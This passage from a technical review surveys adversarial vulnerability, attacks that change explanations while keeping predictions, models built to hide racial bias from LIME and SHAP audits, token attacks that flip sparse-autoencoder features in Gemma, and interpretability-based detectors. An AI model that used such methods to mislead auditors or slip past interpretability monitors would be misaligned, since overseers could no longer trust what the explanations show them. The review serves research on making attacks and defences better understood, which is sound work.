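| Overlap with class 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Overlap with class 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Best attack, pentagon | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Best attack, orthogonal directions | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the pentagon, the attack most changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which are unrelated to its aim. These changes make up about 72% of the total squared change in evidence. If the five class directions were orthogonal, which would require five dimensions, the attack would not change the evidence for unrelated classes.

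Overlap also determines whether the result is an adversarial example. Take an input with evidence of 1 for class 1 and 0.5 for every other class. In the pentagon, the attack reaches the decision boundary at (0.93, 0.57, 0.61, 0.5, 0.39), a change of size 0.19. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence there, so a slightly larger change in the same direction makes the model misclassify the input. With orthogonal directions, the attack reaches the boundary at (0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a change of size 0.35. Classes 1 and 2 have equal evidence at that point, so a larger change makes class 2 the correct answer.

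### Dense mixtures and overlapping features

In an earlier theory, adversarial vulnerability also comes from many small contributions that add up, but the features don't overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied inputs that combine a few features from a large set whose directions are all orthogonal. They proved that, for some tasks of this kind, ordinary training gives a two-layer ReLU network nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs but nearly zero accuracy under small attacks, even with unlimited data.

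The cause is what they call a dense mixture. Gradient descent gives each neuron a large weight on what it should detect and a tiny weight on every other feature. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the mixture gives each a weight of 0.01. A clean input with 25 active features of size 1 and random signs typically adds about 0.05 to the neuron's output. An attacker who shifts all 10,000 features by 0.005 in the matching directions adds 0.5, with a perturbation a tenth as large as the input in Euclidean norm.

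In this theory, adversarial training mostly removes the mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron's weights in place. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. They saw a similar pattern in a ResNet-34 trained on small photographs. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights kept roughly the same direction.

Elhage and colleagues instead attributed the small contributions to superposition. Their toy model compresses a list of sparse features x and tries to reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Without superposition, the weights leading to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can use every ε. In the pentagon, the row is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Ignoring the ReLU, an attack of a given L2 size can move that output 1.58 times as far as it could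 without superposition.

To test this, they made the features sparser, which leads the model to represent more of them in the same number of dimensions, and attacked the model with perturbations a tenth the size of the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. The increase closely followed the number of features per dimension, measured as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions.

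Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition would also predict several known facts, including that robust models perform worse on clean data and are easier to interpret, but they were hesitant about how much it explains in practice. In a brief experiment, they found that adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy model, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input.

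### Casper's objections

In his 2023 review of whether adversarial examples are bugs or features, Stephen Casper argued that this evidence was weaker than it looked, partly because of the measure it used, "features per dimension". Doubling a layer's weights in a ReLU network without biases quadruples this measure but doesn't change the labels the network assigns. A reader replied that the toy model uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would spoil the reconstruction, and that a second measure in the paper, which doesn't depend on scale, broadly agrees with the first. Casper accepted the clarification. His objection still applies to ordinary networks, so later researchers needed another measure for those.

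He also noted that the usual initial weights depend on a layer's width, and that he could find no details of how the toy networks were initialised. Later experiments avoid this problem by keeping the width fixed.

A more serious worry was that the experiment showed only a correlation. A network that has to learn more features may give an attacker more to exploit, whether or not those features overlap.

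Casper gave most weight to a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues, in which deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers have more superposition, the hypothesis predicts the opposite. The same reader questioned that premise, because two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons could have similar amounts of superposition. Casper answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one if both represent the same amount. That is true, but a deep network may not need to hold all its features in every layer, and the study didn't measure superposition, so it is still unclear whether the result counts against the hypothesis.

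### Interventions in both directions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tried to show more than a correlation. They trained 30 toy models that each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying only how often the features were active. Models with more superposition were again more vulnerable, this time to an ordinary gradient attack rather than one derived from the weights.

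They then changed robustness directly by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than models trained without attacked inputs. In the models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training. This answers part of Casper's worry about confounding, because superposition changed while the data stayed the same.

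Vulnerability also depends on factors other than the amount of superposition. It dipped sharply when the features formed opposite pairs, probably because activating one feature in a pair pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 models that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since activations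 are harder to reconstruct when more features share the space. They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

Adversarial training may concentrate the activations in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap. Elimadi found such concentration in the adversarially trained GPT-2 models, and it increased with the strength of the training. The ResNet18 result therefore fits the hypothesis but could have another cause.

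Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that were active on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The interference explanation predicts an increase, because an attacker has to activate many features to move one. But attacked images also differ from the images researchers normally train autoencoders on, and that alone could raise the count.

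### Predicting the attack from the geometry

If attackers exploit interference, the arrangement of the features should predict the perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a larger version of the pentagon example, in which a linear network compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions. They proved that the best L2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

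where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input. They then ran PGD and measured the cosine similarity between its perturbations and this direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients. A linear network without superposition should show the same match. Superposition accounts for what the direction contains, such as the 72% that falls on unrelated classes in the pentagon. Two further checks are more informative. Adding a ReLU and biases to the output barely changed the match, and with 90 classes even attacks that don't use the gradient found related directions, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55.

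Stevinson and colleagues found stronger evidence when they removed the compression. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's label without changing which class had the most evidence. When the researchers forced only one class direction to stay orthogonal to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

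They also varied compression and width separately, and recorded accuracy under attack:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The table shows that the number of features alone can't explain the vulnerability, which helps address Casper's point that a network with more features may simply offer more to exploit. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% accuracy, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. The network with more classes was far more robust because it had more room for them.

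The theory also offers an explanation of transferability. The best attack depends only on the angles between directions, so two networks whose arrangements differ by a rotation share the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together:

- With independent inputs, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
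- With inputs correlated in pairs, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33% transferred.
- With correlations linking all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

This gives a concrete reason why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses. But Allen-Zhu and Li's theory also predicts transferability, because its dense mixtures come from the data and gradient descent rather than from the random starting weights. So transferability alone doesn't favour superposition over their theory.

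### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To move closer to practice, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how far the perturbation pushed each class score according to the input gradients. They correlated this with the pattern that the overlaps in the final layer would predict, leaving out the original and target classes, where a match was guaranteed. The results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were:

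| Width of the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with the predicted pattern | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

When the bottleneck is tight, overlap in the final layer largely determines which other classes an attack disturbs, even though many nonlinear layers separate that layer from the pixels. As the theory predicts, the correlation falls to 0.16 as the bottleneck widens, because little overlap remains for an attack to exploit.

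An explicit bottleneck is not essential. In transformers without one, stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The last row of the table weakens any larger claim. Average overlap fell by about four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues use this row to argue that the vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity, since accuracy improved on clean, blurred and noisy images. But the wide-bottleneck networks stayed about as easy to attack after most of the interference in the final layer had gone. The attacks exploited either interference in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control, or something else.

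### Whether adversarial training reduces the number of features

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it did, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that it sometimes increases superposition.

Their measure starts from a sparse autoencoder. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, then turn the shares into an effective number of features:

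F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because rarely used features count for less. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons N, and superposition begins when F exceeds N. On toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

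Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of different widths against PGD on several image datasets. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features and those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers reached up to four times their original number. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has capacity to spare and removes features when it doesn't.

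The rule has exceptions that the paper doesn't explain. In three-class tasks, for instance, moderate adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. The absolute counts also depend on how the autoencoder is trained, so the paper recommends using them only for comparison.

Elimadi (2026) gives a simpler account of the reduction in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, arguing that adversarially trained models drop their non-robust features and so have fewer left to store. The paper tests this in Gorton and Lewis's toy model, with 30 features multiplied by 6.0 and labelled robust, and 70 multiplied by 0.2 and labelled non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard model dropped none at two of those levels.

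The match is exact, but the set-up nearly guarantees it. The attack was a tenth the size of the average input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 with these settings. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could be several times larger than any one of them, and a model trained to reconstruct the clean input would do better to ignore them. In a real classifier, however, non-robust features can be among the most useful for predicting the label.

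Elimadi's other experiment counts against the explanation. In it, all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was less robust than the rest, yet adversarial training still made the model drop more of them. The harm from interference could explain this without two types of feature. Elimadi does report that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the retained ones. But the paper counts a feature as dropped when its direction has shrunk to a length below 0.01, and scales the directions before comparing them, so the overlaps of dropped features are weak evidence about why the model dropped them.

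Allen-Zhu and Li give a third answer, that adversarial training neither removes features nor learns new ones, but cleans up those already there.

The findings conflict less than the conclusions. Elimadi's toy model has to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, and Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 had to distinguish the many classes of ImageNet. Both are short of capacity, so Bereska and colleagues would also expect a reduction. The two ResNet studies also measured different things. A network might use only a few features for each image, but use different ones across images. An autoencoder would then reconstruct its activations well with few active features, even though the total number of features was high.

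An increase in features also needn't mean more superposition. Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to each network's starting count, and a wide layer that began with far fewer effective features than neurons could double that count without any features having to overlap. Showing that adversarial training can improve robustness while increasing superposition would require cases where effective features already outnumbered neurons, or a direct measurement of the overlaps.

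### A sufficient cause or the main one

The toy experiments establish that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in those settings. Adding compression creates adversarial examples and removing it eliminates them.

Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial vulnerability, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks are vulnerable even though their features are orthogonal. Tsipras and colleagues' toy classifier averages 900 weak signals into one score, so it has no competing features that could overlap, yet a small attack still makes it wrong almost every time.

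There is little evidence on whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in deployed models. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could account for every adversarial phenomenon they know of, but they concede that they can't measure how much it contributes in a real network. The bottleneck experiment comes closest to the missing intervention, and accuracy under attack hardly changed in that experiment.

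Compression might also cause vulnerability in other ways. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey and colleagues, 2026) finds that compressible networks are vulnerable whether the compressibility comes from regularisation, the architecture or the training process, and that the weakness persists under adversarial training. Stevinson and colleagues, who include Barsbey, regard superposition as a refinement of this view, because the amount of compression doesn't determine the attack. Suppose two networks each compress three classes into two dimensions, with classes 1 and 2 at right angles. If class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3's input unchanged. If class 3 instead lies at 45 degrees on the other side of class 1, the same attack changes class 3's input more than any other.

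Better-trained models may also have less of the structure that the theory relies on. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied between training runs. Overlaps in the final layer would then be unlikely to cause shared weaknesses, so transferability between such models would have to be explained by earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues have only begun to examine those layers with sparse autoencoders.

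A more direct test would limit superposition throughout a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Bereska and colleagues suggest doing this with softmax linear units, an alternative activation function. The comparison would have to hold clean accuracy fixed, since a network that stores fewer features may also be worse at its task.

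## Attacks on explanation methods and what they taught

An explanation method computes its result from an input and a model, so anyone who can tamper with either one can change the explanation. From 2017, researchers attacked explanations with the searches used to flip a model's predicted labels. An attacker can change the explanation while keeping the prediction, control both, or build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

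### Same label, different explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the perturbation δ that maximises

D( I(x), I(x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and C(x + δ) = C(x)

where I is the attribution and D measures how much it has changed. The search works like PGD with a different objective, and the label has become a constraint. In one example, a photograph of a trailer truck keeps its label while the bright part of its saliency map moves to a cloud above the truck.

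In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear piece, so its derivative is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore made a copy of the network, replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, and ran the search on the copy. The resulting images also worked on the original network.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on saliency maps for 512 ImageNet images, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. Random noise of that size replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, and the attacks were far more effective. The figure for noise exaggerates the visible damage, because the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. The results for influence functions, which score training images instead of pixels, are easier to interpret. After one signed gradient step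 on a photograph of a rose or sunflower, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated, whereas random noise of about the same size left a rank correlation of 0.8.

Later attacks need less access to the model. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) uses only the model's predictions and explanations. It takes an image that the model confidently assigns to the original image's second most likely class, finds the pixels ranked highest in that image's explanation, and blends them faintly into the original. This changed the explanations more than random noise did at the same blending strength. It also altered the images slightly more, which may account for part of the difference.

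Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, point out that an attack on an explanation, unlike one on a label, has no natural end point, so researchers must decide how much change is enough. In one of their examples, replacing "play" with "toy" in a short text about dogs and tennis cut the similarity between two LIME explanations to 28.9%, low enough to count as a success under a 30% threshold. But the measure gives most weight to the top of the ranking, and the main change was that "tennis" rose from seventh place to first. The altered text also contains the phrase "i toy tennis", which isn't English, so there may have been a real reason for the model to treat the words differently.

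### Controlling the prediction and the explanation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, added the explanation to a targeted attack. For a chosen class t and a chosen map m, they minimised

ℓ(f(x), t) + λ · ‖g(x) − m‖² subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the classification loss and g(x) is the map that the explanation method produces. They attacked four methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. One was the ordinary saliency map. CAM adds up the activations in the last convolutional layer, weighted by how much each contributes to the class. MASK searches for the parts of an image whose replacement with noise lowers the class probability most. RTS trains a second network to predict the important region directly.

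When m was the map of the original image, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 96% to 100% of the time, about as often as plain PGD. The maps stayed similar to the originals, with an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. Zhang and colleagues then asked for maps that highlighted a random patch:

| ResNet-50, random patch as target | Saliency map | CAM | MASK | RTS |
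|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen wrong label obtained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Average distance from the target map | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Average distance from the original map | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The saliency map was the hardest to steer. The attack produced a map only a little closer to the target than to the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack relies on the gradient to change the label, so it can't easily leave the gradient intact.

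They prove a related limit for integrated gradients, which follows from completeness. If an attack raises the probability of a class by 0.9, the attributions for that class must change by at least 0.9 in total. This gives users limited protection, because an attacker can spread the change thinly over tens of thousands of pixels. The limit also applies only to two maps for the same class, whereas a user sees the map for whichever class the model predicts. If the model is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one, the attributions in the two maps have about the same total, and the maps need not differ much.

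Attacks on one explanation method seldom fooled another. When images were built to preserve the RTS map, that map differed from the original by only 0.01 on average, but the CAM map differed by 0.17, close to the 0.22 for ordinary PGD images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each method describes only one aspect of the model, which leaves the attacker free to control the rest. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) later trained a generator to produce a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images while roughly preserving their maps.

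### Models that hide what they use

The developer of a biased model may want to deceive a regulator who inspects it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such a model on data about 6,172 criminal defendants. Like LIME, the related method SHAP queries the model on variants of an input, but it weights them by a rule from game theory. Many of these variants don't look like real defendants, so a second classifier can learn to recognise them. The deployed model is then

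e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

In their experiment, f predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The harmless model ψ used one or two made-up variables unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race as important for any defendant in the test set, although the predictions for real defendants depended entirely on race.

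The deception depends on how well the hidden classifier recognises the variants. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment and measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME failed abruptly once the score reached about 0.75, while SHAP began to fail gradually at about 0.5. Multiplying the two methods' scores together gave explanations that degraded later than SHAP's and more gradually than LIME's. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a detector against the combined method, so they haven't yet tested it against an adaptive attack. A more basic remedy would be to query the model only on realistic inputs, because the detector would then have no variants to recognise.

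Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the same weakness against feature visualisation in 2023. The search for a maximally activating image passes through images that look nothing like photographs. The team added circuits that behave normally on photographs but steer the search towards an arbitrary picture, so the visualisation is unrelated to what the unit does in normal use. They also found that unaltered networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, so visualisations can mislead for a similar reason even when nobody has tampered with the network.

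### When a person sees all three

A classic adversarial example only needs to look unchanged. Vadillo and colleagues argue that when a person also sees the prediction and the explanation, the additional requirements depend on whether the prediction is correct, which class the explanation supports, and what the person knows.

Ghorbani and colleagues' attack leaves the prediction correct but makes its explanation wrong. This matters most where people act on the explanation. A rejected loan applicant might fix the wrong problem, and a doctor might treat the wrong cause. When the prediction is wrong, an explanation that supports the wrong class can convince a user with moderate knowledge. An expert would notice the error unless the input is ambiguous, as when a photograph contains two objects and the explanation highlights the less prominent one. A user with no expertise may accept anything.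 In a self-driving car, nobody has time to read an explanation, so the attacker can ignore it.

By this standard, some of Zhang and colleagues' successes would be hard to use. In one experiment, they gave an image the label of one class and the map of an image from another class. Vadillo and colleagues consider a mismatch between the image, label and explanation the hardest kind of attack to carry out unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues counted a map as plausible if its overlap with the original exceeded 0.5, a rule borrowed from object detection. This rule measures similarity between maps and doesn't test whether a person would believe them.

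The framework also includes an attack with no counterpart in ordinary adversarial research, which Vadillo and colleagues call human error confirmation. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis and the model is right, an attacker can change the model's output to agree with the doctor. The framework is conceptual, and they concede that factors such as expertise are hard to quantify.

### How the gradient turns while the output stays put

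Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility of explanations to curvature. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient of the score by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A linear model has H = 0, so its saliency map is the same for every input, and an attacker can't alter the map by changing the input.

Ghorbani and colleagues' simplest vulnerable model applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of the inputs, S = g(w·x). Its gradient is g′(w·x)·w. The sign perturbation ε·sign(w) changes every entry of that gradient by the same proportion, ε‖w‖₁·g″/g′, which tends to grow with the number of pixels. But multiplying every entry by the same factor doesn't change which pixels rank highest, and it has no effect once the scores are divided by their total, as they are in their experiments. A visibly different map therefore requires the gradient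 to change direction.

A model with two input variables and the score S = √(x₁² + x₂²) shows how this can happen. The score is r everywhere on a circle of radius r around the origin. At (r, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the score entirely to the first variable. At (0, r) it is (0, 1), which attributes the score entirely to the second. If r is 0.1, these points are only 0.14 apart, but if r is 10, moving 0.14 along the circle turns the gradient by less than one degree.

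Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues developed this account for deep networks in 2019. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so the curvature of that surface determines how quickly the gradient can turn as the input moves along it. In ReLU networks, the surface is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the gradient can turn abruptly when the input crosses an edge.

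### Making attributions steadier

As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth function, softplus, when computing the explanation. The slope of softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), changes at a rate of at most β/4. They proved a limit on how far the gradient's direction can turn, and the limit shrinks as β does. Attackers had used the same replacement to find a direction for their search. It is also closely related to SmoothGrad, since for a single ReLU, averaging the gradient over suitably distributed noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. The drawback is that the resulting map describes the smoothed network, while the original network still makes the decisions.

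Alexander Levine, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi used noise to obtain a guarantee, also in 2019. In simplified form, the method makes many noisy copies of an image, marks the highest-scoring pixels in each, and records how often each pixel is marked. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a pixel is marked with probability p, then after any perturbation of L2 size ρ that probability is still at least

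Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ equal to half of σ, a pixel marked 90% of the time can't fall below 78%, and one marked 20% of the time can't rise above 37%. The first pixel is therefore certain to stay ahead of the second. Counting such pairs gives a minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after any attack of that size. The method adapts a technique for certifying classifiers, so the borrowing here is direct.

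A third approach retrains the model. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for the largest change in attribution that an attacker could cause:

L(x) + λ · max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

IG(x, x′) attributes the change in the loss between x and x′ to the individual input variables. By completeness, its entries add up to L(x′) − L(x). If λ is 1 and the plain sum replaces the sum of absolute values, the objective reduces to that of ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the largest value of L(x′). Attribution-robust training is stricter because it also penalises positive and negative attributions that cancel out in the plain sum. Unlike smoothing the explanation, it changes the model itself, so the more stable attribution map describes the network in use.

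### Whether the explanation should have stayed the same

All three remedies assume that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues raise an objection to this assumption themselves. They point out that a saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and that after the attack it correctly measures sensitivity at a different input. They attribute the difference to the network and say the attack doesn't show that the method is broken.

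This seems right for their own attack, but the inference that users draw from the map fails. A doctor who reads a bright region as the reason for a diagnosis expects the same reason to apply to an image that looks identical. The gradient at a single point can't support that expectation, though averaging the gradient over nearby images comes closer.

Whether the attacks of Zhang and colleagues produce maps that are wrong about the classifier depends on the explanation method. A CAM map adds up to the class score, apart from a constant, so if an attack moves the bright area to a random patch, the activations there do supply most of the score. In RTS, a second network, once trained, produces the maps without using the classifier. An attacker can therefore fool the two networks separately, and the map can be wrong about the classifier.

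As a defence, Zhang and colleagues retrained RTS with a term that rewards it for giving attacked images different maps from the originals, because the attack changes the classifier's behaviour. Chen and colleagues instead penalise changes in attribution. Which approach is appropriate depends on whether the model's behaviour changed, which can't be judged from stability alone. Ladner and Althoff give the extreme case of a replacement network whose active internal features are the same for every input, so its explanations would be perfectly stable but useless.

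The objection is least reassuring in the case of Slack and colleagues. LIME accurately describes how their model treats the synthetic variants, but a regulator wants to know how the model treats real defendants, and the explanation is false about them.

### Internal features under attack

The objection matters most for sparse autoencoders, because researchers read their features as a description of what a language model represents. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted greedy coordinate gradient, the token search used in attacks on language models, to change these features. They replaced or added only one token, and averaged the results over every position in the prompt.

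In the main experiment, on the open model Gemma 2 9B, one token was enough to reduce the overlap with the original active features to roughly 20–30%. Other attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the active features of an unrelated text. About 90% of attempts to switch off a particular feature succeeded. The attacks consistently failed only at switching on the features with the lowest activations, many of which probably never activate on any input.

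Li and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is at fault, because the model's own activations barely changed. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations to detect one broad property, such as whether a prompt is harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often.

That shows the broad property survived, but a prompt can stay harmful while much else about it changes. The autoencoder's encoder is a single linear layer followed by a threshold. A small change in the model's activations can push weak features across the threshold, but it can't easily replace strong ones. In one published example, three of the five most active features dropped out of the top five, which suggests that the model's activations had changed considerably. The fact that the probes kept working doesn't show they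 are more robust either, since the attacks targeted the autoencoder.

Rewording without an attack gives a fairer test of everyday reliability. When Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, but the particular features they tracked never switched on or off. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording in five families of open models, looking for rewordings that changed them most. The overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, averaged over layers:

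| Model | Type of network | One synonym | Whole sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means that about five did. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activated features for the biological sense of "culture", but replacing a word with a synonym made features for workplace culture dominant. An auditor relying on these features would have approved a request that should have been refused.

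Some of this instability comes from the models, since synonyms can also change GPT-2's predictions. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare how far the activations move with how much the features change, giving strong features more weight than those near the threshold. Until then, a list of active features is best read as a description of one wording. A feature that stays active across many rewordings is better evidence that the model represents the concept, though an attacker may still be able to switch it off.

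## Explanations and internal features as defences

If a model mislabels an attacked input for unusual reasons, a defender who can see those reasons could reject the input. Researchers have built detectors on this idea since 2018, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he hopes for something similar with language models.

### The argument for interpretation as a defence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

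1. A model's reasons for its output on an attacked input differ from its reasons on ordinary inputs.
2. An interpretation method reveals those reasons.
3. An attacker can't easily make the reasons look ordinary while keeping the wrong output.
4. So a defender who checks the reasons can detect or prevent the attack.

Papers on detectors usually defend the first two premises and say little about the third. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) is an exception, arguing that an attacker would have to fool both the model and its attribution. Masking a few input variables with high attribution scores tended to change the label of an attacked input but not of a natural one. The attacks of the time couldn't avoid this effect, but they weren't designed to evade this kind of detection.

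In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei makes the most ambitious claim for interpretability as a defence. It concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers can add filters, but the number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and the only way to find one is to try it. Amodei suggests that if developers could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". This would depend on future tools, which Amodei expects within five to ten years.

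The case for guarding a model's internal mechanisms is stronger than the case for detectors because it needn't rely on recognising signs of known attacks. If every jailbreak had to work through a few mechanisms, such as one that switches off refusal, a defender could guard those mechanisms however many jailbreak prompts there were.

The first premise is doubtful for image classifiers. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes one detector as based on the assumption that accurate predictions should rely on features people can understand. But Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled data suggests that standard classifiers also use imperceptible patterns to classify ordinary photographs. An attack may then exploit an unusual combination of the features the model normally uses. A detector could still detect that combination, but it would differ from ordinary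 ones only in degree.

### Neurons for noses

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI for face recognition. In their example, an imperceptible change makes the network VGG-Face label a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley. The eyes, nose and mouth have hardly changed, so they can't be what the new label depends on. AmI tries to expose this as follows:

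1. Take a photograph, replace one attribute, such as the nose, with other people's noses, and record which neurons change most.
2. Paste the original nose into photographs of other people, and record which neurons hardly change.
3. Keep the neurons that appear in both sets, which Tao and colleagues call attribute witnesses. A majority vote over ten photographs settles the final list.
4. Make a copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons.
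5. Run each new input through both networks, and flag it if they disagree.

Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs. Feature squeezing, a leading detector that simplifies the image and checks whether the label changes, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

The following year, Carlini (2019) reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*

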